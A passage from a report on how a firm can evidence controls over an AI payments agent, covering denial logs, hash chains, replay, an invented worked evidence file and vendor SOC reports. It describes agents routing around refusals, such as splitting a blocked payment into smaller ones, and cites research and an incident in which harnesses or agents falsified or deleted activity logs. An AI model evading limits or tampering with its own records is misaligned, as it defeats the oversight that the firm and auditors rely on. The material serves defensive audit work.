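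Testers should also check that the old limit returns when a temporary exception ends. Citigroup raised one of its limits during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it until after the $444 billion basket in May 2022. Suppose the British subsidiary raises its daily limit for each supplier from £25,000 to £60,000 for the last week of December. The software should store the end date with the exception and restore the old limit automatically. On the first working day of January, a tester should request a £30,000 payment to one supplier, which the software should refuse. A £70,000 payment would be a poor test because the software would refuse it under either limit.

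## What logs can and cannot prove

A test payment shows what the account check did at one moment. For the rest of the year, the insurer relies on logs. If an examiner asks whether the agent ever paid an unlisted account, the insurer will probably start by exporting a log. How well this answers the question depends on what the insurer claims and which system wrote the log.

### Four claims, four kinds of record

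The insurer could use logs to support four different claims about the payments agent.

| Claim | What the insurer needs |
|---|---|
| A payment of $12,000 to the caterer happened | The bank's record of the debit |
| The insurer's rules permitted it | The rule in force at that moment, the supplier file as it then stood, and any approval naming that amount and account |
| The payment software refused the $48,000 payment | A denial record, and bank records showing that the money did not leave by another route |
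| No payment to an unlisted account went out in March | Every debit in March, from a source the agent cannot write to, compared with the supplier file as it stood at each payment |

Even the first claim can be wrong if the insurer relies on a log of decisions, because an entry that reads "allow" doesn't prove that the agent did anything. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested Oathpost, Shaw's own system, which decides whether an agent's action may go ahead and stores the decision before answering. Shaw crashed, froze or slowed its components in 65 of 70 runs and compared all 155,946 requests with the log. The log held 287 decisions that never reached the software that had asked for them. Another 4,548 decisions arrived more than two seconds after the request, when the standard client software would already have stopped waiting.

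The second claim depends on details that ordinary logs often leave out. A draft on auditing agents at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, notes that existing mechanisms tend to capture isolated events without consistently showing who delegated what to whom, or how permissions changed. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if no record contains a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log holds. The insurer therefore needs a log that includes account numbers.

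When an agent logs a person's approval, the entry is only the agent's account of it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions holds no approval for that recipient and attachment. The insurer has the same problem if the agent, rather than the payment software, records a manager's approval.

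The insurer also has to save the rule as it stood at the time of the decision. *CATP* (2026), a design for signed authorisation receipts, copies its policy reference from the record made at that time, because the policy file may have changed since.

### What a denial record should contain

Sure (2026), in *CAGE-1*, a proposed framework for judging whether a company's agents are ready for use, works through a $75,000 payment that needs approval because it exceeds a $50,000 threshold. The software prepares the payment, holds it and writes a receipt. A similar record for the insurer's $48,000 payment could look like this:

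| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Pay $48,000 to the new account on the cleaning contractor's invoice |
| Requester and authority | The payments agent, which may pay listed suppliers only |
| Rule and version | Receiving account must be in the supplier file, version 3 |
| Information used | Supplier file as of 9:02 that morning |
| Decision and reason | Refused, account not listed |
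| Enforcement point and time | Payment software, 9:03 |
| Related attempts | None for this invoice |

The last row matters because an agent may try another way after a refusal. If the approval rule refuses a $48,000 payment and the agent then sends five payments of $9,600, the denial record is accurate, but the full amount has still been paid. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends a modified email after its first one is blocked. An auditor who sees only the second email cannot tell whether it was a legitimate correction or a way around the rule. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that records accepted and rejected operations in the same linked format, each with a reason code, which makes such sequences easier to find.

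The insurer also has to show that the refusal had its intended effect. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) calls this "null effect on deny", meaning that after a refusal, no later step in the same branch of work may change anything. A program can check the log for violations, but it cannot find a change that nobody logged. The paper assumes that the log is complete, which depends on how the firm has set up its systems and cannot be guaranteed by cryptography. To support this assumption, Rhodes and Kang give only one component the credentials to make changes. For the insurer, this would mean that only the payment software can log in to the bank.

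### When the log shows no refusals

Suppose a larger firm's agent takes 10,000 actions in a month and the denial log is empty. The control may have had nothing to refuse, or it may be broken and letting everything through. The firm can estimate which is more likely if it knows how often the agent normally attempts forbidden actions.

If 0.05% of actions are forbidden attempts, the firm should expect five refusals. The probability that a working control shows none is (1 − 0.0005)^10,000, or about 0.7%. Now suppose that 2% of such controls are dead at any given time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this one is dead is

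0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0067) ≈ 75%

Out of 10,000 such controls, 200 would not work, and all 200 would have empty logs. Of the 9,800 working controls, only about 66 would have empty logs. So 200 of the roughly 266 empty logs would come from controls that don't work.

The result is very different when forbidden attempts are rare. The middle row below uses the insurer's 6,000 invoices and the earlier assumption that one in 10,000 has false bank details.

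| Forbidden attempts | Actions | Expected refusals | Chance a working control shows none | Chance the control is dead if the log shows none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 75% |
| 0.01% | 6,000 | 0.6 | 55% | 3.6% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 2.2% |

In the bottom row, a month of silence raises the estimate from 2% to 2.2%, so the firm learns almost nothing. The insurer learns only slightly more from a year.

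The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but agents often retry. If the five refusals in a typical month come from one invoice that the agent tried five times, the firm should expect only one bad invoice a month. A working control would then log no refusals in about 37% of months, and an empty log would raise the chance that the control is not working to only about 5%. The firm should therefore count each refused invoice once, however many times the agent retries it.

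In practice, few firms know their rate of forbidden attempts or the share of their controls that are dead. They can avoid having to guess by sending seeded bad requests through the ordinary route, as in the test of human reviewers. There are three likely results:

- The software refuses the payment and writes a denial record, so both the control and the log worked.
- The software refuses the payment but writes no record. The control worked, but the log is losing refusals, and its empty months mean nothing.
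- The payment goes out. The control failed, whatever the log says.

One refused attempt shows that a control is working in at least one place, but it could still be off elsewhere. At Knight Capital, a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. If an account check were off on one of eight servers and the software assigned payments at random, a single seeded payment would miss the fault seven times in eight. A firm would need 23 randomly assigned payments for a 95% chance of finding the fault, or eight if it sent one to each server.

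### Why the last claim needs a second record

A full set of denial records cannot show that no forbidden payment took effect, because it covers only the attempts that reached the account check. Zhao proves a general version of this point by comparing two possible histories. In the first, the agent makes two permitted payments and logs both. In the second, it also makes a third payment, to an unlisted account, and does not log it. The agent's log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only that log has to reach the same verdict in both. Either "no forbidden payment" or "a forbidden payment" would be wrong in one of the histories, so the auditor can be sure of avoiding error only by answering "undecidable".

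Zhao concludes that to support a claim about every action, a firm needs records that would reveal any violation and that neither the agent nor its operators write. Disproving such a claim is much easier. For example, one bank debit to an account that was not in the supplier file at the time disproves the claim that an agent pays only listed accounts, provided the file's history is complete. The current file is not enough, because somebody could have added an account, paid it and then removed it.

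*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a second record helps. The researchers studied coding agents, each run by a harness, a program that passes the model's requests to its tools and also writes the log. They kept a separate ledger of the messages between model and harness, the processes that ran and the files that changed. They made one harness falsify its log in 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. Comparing the log with the ledger exposed all 28 falsifications.

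In a harder test, the researchers fixed their comparison rules before producing any logs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The method should carry over to payments, but these rates may not, because the agents worked on programming tasks that took at most seven minutes.

Careful reading did not reliably detect altered logs. Given only the logs from an earlier set of runs, one AI model identified 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Panels of three people identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

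The insurer already has a second record in its bank statements, which it should compare with the payment software's log. A debit with no matching log entry suggests that a payment bypassed the software or that a log record was lost, and a logged payment with no debit probably never happened. The agent also needs its own login so that its actions can be distinguished from a person's. In Zhao's example, the mail system shows four emails and the agent's log shows three, but a person could have sent the fourth from the same account.

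How independent a record needs to be depends on the claim. The payment software's log can reveal a payment that the agent failed to report. But the bank's records are better evidence that the account check worked, because the same fault could affect both the check and the software's log.

### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

Suppose the insurer has collected the right records. It still has to show that nobody has changed them since. The usual method has several steps:

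1. The software computes a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that changes if any character in the record changes.
2. It includes the previous record's hash in each calculation. In symbols, hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where eᵢ is the record, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". The records now form a hash chain.
3. An auditor recomputes the hashes. If somebody has altered record 40, its hash no longer matches, and they would have to recompute that hash and every later one to hide the change.
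4. The software signs the records with a secret key, so that somebody without the key cannot forge replacements.
5. At regular intervals, the insurer sends the latest hash and the number of records to another party, such as its auditor. This is a checkpoint. If the insurer later uses its own key to rewrite an earlier record, the new chain will not match.

The last step is easy to neglect because the first four can happen inside the firm. Nian and colleagues rank signed records as the strongest of four levels of integrity, but a signature gives little protection against whoever holds the key. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which keeps the agent's audit chain on a separate machine, acknowledges that somebody with enough access could rewrite the whole chain, and that only an outside copy of the latest hash would reveal it. That copy could be stored with a timestamping service or on a blockchain. Brömme (2026),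 in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, proposes using a blockchain for selected events but does not test it.

Checkpoints also don't protect records added since the last one. If the insurer sends a checkpoint each midnight, someone with access to the software and its key could delete a 3 p.m. record at 5 p.m. without breaking the chain. In Shaw's tests, several hundred records at a time were still waiting for a checkpoint.

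### Missing records

A hash chain protects only the records in it. The harness in Dai and colleagues' first test sealed its log with a hash chain, and the chain verified in all 28 falsified runs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that its design protects recorded events but does not aim to ensure that every event reaches the recorder.

Records can also disappear by accident. Shaw changed a database setting so that the database confirmed each record before writing it to disk, then crashed the database in five runs. The records of seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared, with at least one lost in every run. All five chains still verified, because losing the newest records only makes a chain shorter. With the safer setting, Shaw found no missing decisions in any of the 70 runs. The losses under the changed setting show that Shaw's checker could detect missing decisions.

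Oathpost avoids this kind of loss by storing the record safely before it gives a decision. The firm must still configure the agent's side to block the action when no decision arrives, because the product's default was to let the action proceed and raise an alert. Storing the record first also slows decisions. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's agents could get about 58 decisions a second before delays became long, which might be a problem for a trading firm but not for an insurer with 6,000 invoices a year.

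A future standard may not close the gap either. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format at the IETF, and Shaw reports that a later version adds signed statements of completeness. If the insurer signs a statement that its log is complete, an auditor can hold the insurer to that statement, but still needs the bank's records to check whether it is true.

### Replaying a decision

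Replay means running a past decision again from its stored inputs. To replay the account check, the insurer needs the account number, the rule and the supplier file as it stood at the time. The replay should produce the same refusal. The insurer can also change one input, as Sure suggests, by adding the missing approval for the held $75,000 payment and confirming that the payment would then go through.

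If the insurer replays the decision with the same code, the replay will reproduce any bug in that code. *Runtime Authorization* therefore uses a separate checker that shares no code with the original and works from the records, the starting state and the registered rules.

An agent's reasoning is harder to replay. Rhodes and Kang list what the firm would have to save, including the version of the planning software, a fingerprint of the model, the random seeds and every response from an outside tool. An insurer that rents its model may not be able to get some of these. It can still replay the account check exactly, which matters more for showing why the payment stopped.

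### How a sound log can still mislead

Suppose the insurer's log is complete, sealed with outside checkpoints and fully replayable. It could still mislead an auditor in at least four ways.

The rule may be wrong even when the log is accurate. If the agent had paid the contractor's invoice into the caterer's account under the insurer's original rule, the log would have correctly recorded the payment as permitted, and replay would have confirmed it.

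Information may be false before it reaches the log. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed a failed software test into a pass before the result reached the model or the log, so their record of the model's messages also showed a pass. Only a separate record of what the computer had done revealed the change, and it did so in all 11 runs where a test had failed. A payment log would be misleading in the same way if a fraudster had persuaded a clerk to add a false account to the supplier file.

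The wrong people may control the records. *CATP* notes that its signed receipts cannot prove that the computer issuing them was trustworthy or carried out the steps in the stated order. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites two controls in a widely used NIST catalogue, one for separating duties and one for protecting audit records from alteration and deletion. Neither would be of much use at the insurer if the person who runs the agent could also delete its logs. The agent shouldn't be able to edit them either. Brömme cites a 2026 incident in which investigators found that AI agents had tried to alter or delete transcripts of their own activity.

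Finally, the log may cover too little. A complete record of one bank connection does not show what happened on the old payroll connection, and the log's seal will look just as convincing despite the gap.

### Is a log evidence of control?

Sure argues that logs are usually not enough to prove that a control stops harmful actions before they happen. A company can have logs, dashboards and records of human review and still let a forbidden payment through, because "compliance evidence is not control". Sure says the company must show that the software checked authority, policy and evidence before the payment took effect. This distinction is useful, although Sure's receipts are also a kind of log. They are better evidence than an activity log because the enforcement point writes them when it decides, and because they record what did not happen. Sure offers no experiment, and the scores that improve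 from "manual" to "assured" in the $75,000 example are illustrations.

Nian and colleagues emphasise that enforcement and auditing reinforce each other. Software that intercepts an action already has the request, the rule and the decision, so it can write a much better record than anyone could reconstruct afterwards. They cite tests of a system called Aegis, which blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, including the time to evaluate the rules. These results show that a firm can enforce rules and keep signed records without much delay. They are weaker evidence of security. Even if the 48 attacks had been independent and chosen at random, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be about 6%, and real attackers adapt.

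These positions are compatible. A good enforcement point produces good records almost automatically, but those records improve enforcement only if someone reads them and changes a rule.

Zhao's method requires the firm to state its claim before anyone opens a log. The firm names the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the test for deciding whether the claim holds. "Our agent is safe" is too vague to pass, but "In March the agent made no payment to an account missing from the supplier file" can pass if the bank's records and the history of the file are complete. Zhao's case is invented and the method is untested, but the proof about missing records does not depend on an experiment. It assumes that the independent party records events accurately, which the insurer can reasonably expect of its bank.

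Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, also wants firms to design audit records as evidence from the start, rather than as "logging tagged for compliance". Tallam measured only the part of the design that evaluates rules. None of these papers tested whether an examiner or auditor would accept the resulting records.

### What logs do well

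Preventive controls stop only actions that somebody thought to forbid, but logs can reveal problems nobody anticipated. When Dai and colleagues compared ordinary, unaltered logs with their outside ledger, they found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, sometimes rejected a model's reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This affected 19 of its 28 runs in one set of tests, and nothing in the logs alone showed that anything was missing. The insurer might similarly discover that a supplier has been sending the same bill under two invoice numbers, which its block on repeated numbers would not catch.

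After a loss, logs help establish who was responsible. The payments agent may have acted on a clerk's instruction, used a supplier's software and relied on a manager's approval, so the record needs to name the agent, clerk, supplier and manager. Those names are hard to fill in later. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical marks in each agent's text so that an investigator can tell which agent wrote what. When all the agents' names were removed, the method attributed only 22–24% of the work correctly, though the alternatives reached 4% at most.

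Logs also show where a limit needs to change. A cluster of permitted payments at $9,600, which a review of refusals would miss, suggests that something is avoiding the $10,000 approval rule. If most refusals involve genuine suppliers who have changed banks, the insurer should verify new accounts sooner instead of loosening the check.

Some firms must keep logs by law and may need them quickly. Brömme notes that organisations covered by NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Keeping complete logs can conflict with duties to delete personal data. *aiAuthZ* deals with this by leaving the encrypted personal details out of the hash calculation. The insurer could then erase a supplier's personal details and still prove that the software had refused a payment to that supplier.

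## Assembling the evidence file, with a worked example

By now the insurer has settings, test results, approvals, logs and bank statements, probably spread across several departments. An examiner who received them all in one folder would still have to work out what they were meant to prove. An evidence file should start with a claim and include only the material relevant to it.

The file below is invented, including every date and figure. It covers the payments agent for the 39 weeks from 1 January to 30 September 2026, during which the agent handled 4,500 invoices. The insurer prepared it for an examiner's visit on 1 December.

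### Writing a claim that could be false

The insurer first drafted its main claim as "no payment above the limit leaves without a second approval". Three of these terms were imprecise. "Payment" could mean a single transfer, and then the claim would stay true even if the agent split a large invoice into transfers below the limit. "Second approval" implies a first one, although the only earlier decision was the agent's. "Leaves" could refer to leaving the agent, the payment software or the insurer's bank account.

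The final version reads: "Between 1 January and 30 September 2026, the bank paid no supplier invoice above $10,000 at the payments agent's request unless a manager had first approved the amount and the receiving account." The insurer attaches these details:

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Supplier invoices that the agent pays from the main US account |
| Outside the scope | Payroll, direct debits, payments that staff make by hand, and the British subsidiary |
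| Owner | Head of accounts payable |
| Exceptions | Emergency accommodation after floods, up to $25,000 an invoice, with approval by the next working day; used twice |
| What would disprove the claim | Bank debits above $10,000 for one invoice, with no earlier approval and no recorded exception |

How often staff used the exception matters as much as its wording. Two emergency payments in nine months are exceptions, but 200 would mean the insurer usually approves large payments after making them.

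For each claim, the insurer should also state whether it believes the claim held. Similarly, ESMA expects EU trading firms to state in their yearly self-assessment whether they consider themselves compliant with each relevant article of RTS 6, and to explain why.

### Three harms and their evidence

The main claim is about overpayment. The file also contains similar claims about payments to new accounts and changes to supplier details, and one table summarises the evidence for all three.

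| Harm | Control | Enforcement point | Design evidence | Test result | Operating record | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpayment | Hold on invoices above $10,000 until a manager approves | Payment software, where it receives single requests (until 28 July) | Written rule that adds up all payments on one invoice | 39 of 39 weekly single-request tests held; no batch tests until 29 July, then 10 of 10 held | 162 large invoices: 153 approved first, 4 refused, 2 emergencies, 3 paid without approval | Batch uploads bypassed the hold from 4 May to 14 July |
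| Payment to a new account | Hard block unless the account is the one listed for that supplier | Payment software, just before it instructs the bank | Written rule and walkthrough | 39 of 39 weekly tests refused | 63 invoices refused: 62 genuine changes of bank and 1 fraud | The check cannot tell whether a listed account is genuine |
| Change of supplier details | Agent has no permission to edit; one clerk enters a change and another telephones the supplier | Database that holds the supplier file | List of permissions and written procedure | 9 of 9 monthly edits with the agent's login failed | 71 changes, all by authorised clerks | No record of a telephone call for 5 changes |

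The account check relies on the supplier file, so the five changes without a recorded call also weaken the evidence about new accounts. The PCAOB has auditors consider how deficiencies interact, because several small ones can add up to a material weakness. The insurer can close this gap with little effort by calling the five suppliers on numbers it held before the changes and listing what it has paid to those accounts.

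The agent never tried to edit the supplier file, so for that control the insurer relies more on the list of permissions and the monthly tests.

Templates can help with the layout, but the insurer could not have learned from one that its software had a batch upload. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) includes starter templates for risk assessments, control tests and metrics. According to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026), the guidance covers automated transaction processing and autonomous task execution, both of which the payments agent does.

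### Reporting and repairing the batch upload

On 4 May the vendor of the payment software released an update that let users upload many payments in one file. By default, the update gave the agent's login permission to do this. On 9 June, 31 invoices fell due and the agent uploaded them together. Three were above the limit, at $14,200, $18,700 and $28,500. The software applied the hold only to payments submitted individually, so the bank paid all 31.

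A clerk found this on 14 July while comparing June's bank debits with managers' approvals. The three invoices were genuine and the insurer lost nothing. Ten weekly tests had passed while the fault was present, because each sent only one request.

It would be misleading for the insurer to report that the control worked for 98% of large invoices, because for 72 days the hold could not have stopped any batched payment, whatever its size. The PCAOB has auditors consider the total of the transactions exposed to a deficiency when they judge how large a misstatement could result from it. The insurer should therefore report how much the agent could have sent by batch as well as the $61,400 it did send. The account check comes later in the software and still covered batches, so the money could go only to listed suppliers. This limits the harm, but a listed supplier could still have received far too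 much.

The insurer also has to report that its main claim was false, because it said no large invoice went out without approval and three did. Under PCAOB standards a control can be effective despite an occasional deviation, because auditors look for reasonable assurance, but the insurer's claim allowed no exceptions. It can still make a narrower claim for 1 January to 3 May and for 15 July to 30 September. For the 72 days in between, it can say from the bank's records that only three large invoices went out without approval, but it can't say that the hold prevented others.

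The batch upload exposed a missing control, which the PCAOB counts as a deficiency in design. The hold worked as designed on every request it received, so retraining staff or restarting the hold would not have fixed the problem.

The file records the repair in order:

1. On 14 July the head of accounts payable removed the agent's permission to upload batches, confirmed that an upload now failed, and told the compliance officer, internal audit and the external auditor.
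2. By 17 July internal audit had compared every bank debit since 4 May with the approvals and found no other unapproved large invoices.
3. On 28 July developers moved the hold next to the account check, at the point where the software instructs the bank. Single requests and batches now both pass through it.
4. On 29 July a tester who had not worked on the repair uploaded a batch containing a $12,000 invoice and another invoice split into small payments. The software held both and released the permitted payments in the same batch.
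5. The insurer added a batch to its weekly tests and checked its claims and refund systems for the same fault.

The compliance officer also has to check whether any law or contract requires the insurer to notify somebody else.

The insurer should keep the evidence about the old version of the hold, because an examiner who asks what protected the insurer in June will need it. An external auditor giving an opinion on controls at 31 December may not need to test the old version if the new one has run for long enough.

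Each known gap also needs an owner and a repair date, since a written list of unrepaired gaps shows that the firm knew about them. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026* (2026) includes a settled action over a failure to fix previously identified anti-money-laundering deficiencies.

### Ranking the evidence

The table runs from the weakest kind of evidence to the strongest. The costs are rough guesses for this insurer.

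| Evidence | Cost | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Almost nothing, if it already exists | Records what the insurer meant to forbid | Software may not follow it |
| Screenshot | Five minutes | Can preserve what a manager saw before approving | Covers one screen at one moment, perhaps on a test system |
| Live setting | A day to automate a daily export, then very little | Can cover every day of the period | The software may not obey the setting |
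| Test | An hour a week, or less if automated | Shows the software refusing a real attempt | Covers only the routes and cases that somebody tried |
| Independent repetition | About ten working days a year | Depends less on the builders' assumptions and interests | Expensive, so the insurer does it rarely |

The ranking compares single pieces of evidence that are equally relevant. A weaker kind can be more useful if it covers something the stronger kind missed. The weekly tests kept passing, but a daily export of the agent's permissions would have shown the new batch permission on 5 May, 70 days before the clerk found the problem. The insurer now compares each day's export with the previous one and sends any difference to the owner.

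Exports are also better than screenshots for routine settings. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) describes tools that automatically collect data from a client's systems, so the client does not have to submit dozens of screenshots. The insurer should record which system each export came from, when it ran and who could have changed it.

Bank records need the same care because the insurer usually handles them before an auditor sees them. A new paragraph in the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence covers electronic information that a company obtains from outside and gives to its auditor. It applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Policy Statement on Evaluating Reliability of External Electronic Information* explains that auditors must understand the source and how the company received,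 kept and processed the information, and must test either the information or the controls over it. The insurer should keep the bank's original file, because a spreadsheet that a clerk has sorted and filtered is weaker evidence, even if every number in it is correct.

The insurer has to decide who is independent enough to repeat the tests. ESMA does not consider the head of a trading desk independent of the desk's traders, and doubts that an IT department has the power and procedures to challenge them. By the same reasoning, neither the head of accounts payable nor the software team should repeat the tests for this file. Internal audit could do it.

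The insurer doesn't need all five kinds of evidence for every control. A policy and a monthly sample may be enough for expense categories, but the risk of paying a fraudster justifies the cost of independent tests.

### What a vendor's report covers

The insurer rents its payment software, so part of the control runs on computers that it cannot inspect. The vendor offers two System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, in which an outside accountant examines the vendor's controls. Both are type 2 reports, which cover operating effectiveness as well as design. AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), from the American accountants' professional body, sets out the differences:

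| | SOC 1 type 2 | SOC 2 type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls likely to affect customers' financial reporting | Controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy |
| Standard of success | The control objectives in the vendor's description | The vendor's service commitments and system requirements, judged by AICPA criteria |
| Main readers | Customers and the auditors of their accounts | Customers, business partners and regulators who understand the system |
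| Contents | System description, management's assertion, auditor's opinion, tests and results | The same |

A SOC 2 report may cover only some of the listed subjects, and a report on security alone may contain nothing about whether payments are correct. If the vendor never undertook to hold large payments in a batch, an auditor could also give it a clean opinion without testing for such a hold. The insurer should look for the hold in the list of tests and read exactly what the auditor did.

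Financial auditors increasingly depend on these reports. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* notes that, as companies move their accounting systems to the cloud, SOC 1 reports often replace the detailed testing auditors used to do on on-site systems.

**Controls left to the customer.** A vendor's controls usually work only if its customers do their part, which accountants call "complementary user entity controls". The British cloud company ANS (2024) asserts that its controls operated effectively from August 2023 to July 2024, provided that the controls it assumed its customers and subcontractors had in place did too. Linford & Co's *SOC 2 Type 2 Reports* gives the example of software that lets customers add and remove their own users. The vendor cannot know that a clerk has left the insurer, so the insurer has to remove the clerk's login.

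Suppose the insurer's vendor lists 14 such controls, including one that makes customers responsible for restricting what each login can do. The insurer assigned owners to the other 13 but overlooked this one. The vendor's clean report didn't conflict with the batch failure, because the insurer was responsible for setting the permission. The file should list all 14 controls, with an owner and evidence for each.

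Subcontractors create a similar gap. ANS (2025) uses Microsoft Azure for hosting, but its system description does not disclose Azure's actual controls. A customer that depends on those controls needs separate evidence about them.

The report from the insurer's vendor covers 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026, so it ends five weeks before the update that introduced batch uploads and eight months before the examiner's visit. When significant time has passed since the period a report covers, PCAOB standards have the auditor ask about changes in the vendor's controls, staff, reports and contracts, and about errors in its processing. If the risk is high enough, the auditor may need to get more evidence, for instance by visiting the vendor to test the controls or asking the vendor's auditor to do more work.

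Vendors often offer a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since the report, but no auditor has tested that claim. The insurer's weekly tests are better evidence because they run on the current version of the software.

In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a company that automates compliance work, of fabricating SOC 2 evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve denies this, saying that independent auditors issue the opinions and that it supplied only standard templates. Whether or not the accusation is true, a customer who reads only the auditor's conclusion can't judge the quality of the examination behind it.

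Accountants had already described weaker work. One told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from some providers would be identical except for the client's logo. Rushed examiners may also rely too much on questioning the client. The AICPA has now told accountants who review other firms' work to look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), reviewers who suspect a problem may compare about five of a firm's SOC 2 engagements, because copying often isn't visible in a single file.

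A customer can also check on the auditor. Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) points to an AICPA database of firms' peer reviews and suggests asking whether the auditor has a relationship with a company that sells compliance tools. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026) warns that an arrangement with such a company can threaten an auditor's independence if it limits the auditor's scope or access to evidence.

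KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that when vendors build agents into accounting systems, standard SOC 1 reports may not address all the risks, and customers may be unable to see or control important safeguards over the model. According to KPMG, the AICPA plans to update its SOC 2 criteria to cover AI. The AICPA is also piloting a certificate for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027.

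That company has already certified a KPMG agent that interviews the firm's staff about their expertise. A KPMG representative told CFO Dive that the certificate is "evidence of rigor" but does not eliminate risk. Even if the insurer's vendor obtained a similar certificate, the insurer would still have to test its own installation.

### Outsourcing the software but keeping the responsibility

ESMA states in its briefing on algorithmic trading that a firm using another company's algorithms or trading tools remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with MiFID II and RTS 6. That responsibility includes setting up, calibrating and testing the pre-trade controls.

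ESMA recognises that a firm may lack direct control over a system it rents. The firm can then require the provider by contract to meet the technical requirements that the firm can't meet itself, but the firm remains responsible if the provider fails to do so. The firm should also help to choose the limits, because a provider does not know how much risk each customer wants to take. Likewise, if another company in its group runs the firm's risk management, the firm still needs a designated internal function that helps to set the controls.

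The contract should give the firm continuing access to data, test documents and records. It should also let the firm monitor, suspend or end the trading without the provider's consent or help. A right to suspend is of little use if only the provider's engineers can do it, so the firm should practise suspending the system without them.

The insurer can use this approach for its supplier payments. The file would include the contract terms on access to records, the date the insurer last suspended the agent without calling the vendor, and the reasons for the $10,000 limit. The insurer would need to explain the limit just as fully if it were the vendor's default.

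### What an examiner would ask

An examiner might ask the following questions about this file. As in the OCC's framework, some concern the controls and others concern the evidence that the controls keep working.

| Question | Answer that would fail | Answer the file supports |
|---|---|---|
| Did your main claim hold all year to 30 September? | "Yes, apart from a minor incident with no loss." | No. Three large invoices went out by batch without approval, and the hold did not cover batches for 72 days. |
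| How many routes can the agent use to pay somebody? | "One, the payment software." | Single requests and batch uploads, checked against the bank's list of logins. |
| Can you show me a refusal now? | "Here is last year's test report." | Yes, with a test payment to the insurer's own unlisted account, sent both ways. |
| Who can change the limit or switch off the hold? | "Only administrators." | Named people, with every change since January and its approval. |
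| How do you know that managers read what they approve? | "The log contains 153 approvals." | The file has copies of what they saw and four refusals, but no results from seeded bad requests yet. |
| How do you know the vendor's control works? | "It has a SOC 2 report." | The insurer's own tests, the relevant tests in the vendor's reports, and the 14 controls left to customers. |
| What happens if the vendor does not answer the telephone? | "Our contract guarantees support." | Staff can suspend the agent themselves, and the file gives the date of the last drill. |

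The examiner will also ask what has changed since 30 September. Under PCAOB standards, the evidence an auditor needs to extend interim results to a later date depends on the control's risk, the strength of the earlier evidence, the time that has passed and the possibility of significant changes. If the risk is low, asking the staff may be enough. The insurer should not rely on staff answers alone here, because it rebuilt the hold in July after a vendor's update created a way around it. It can also provide daily exports of the settings and the results of eight more weekly tests, the last on 25 November.

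Another difficult question is about the five supplier changes with no recorded telephone call. The insurer can't answer "We verify every change" because its records don't support that. If it has since reached four of the suppliers, it should say so, and add that it has blocked payments to the fifth until somebody confirms the account.
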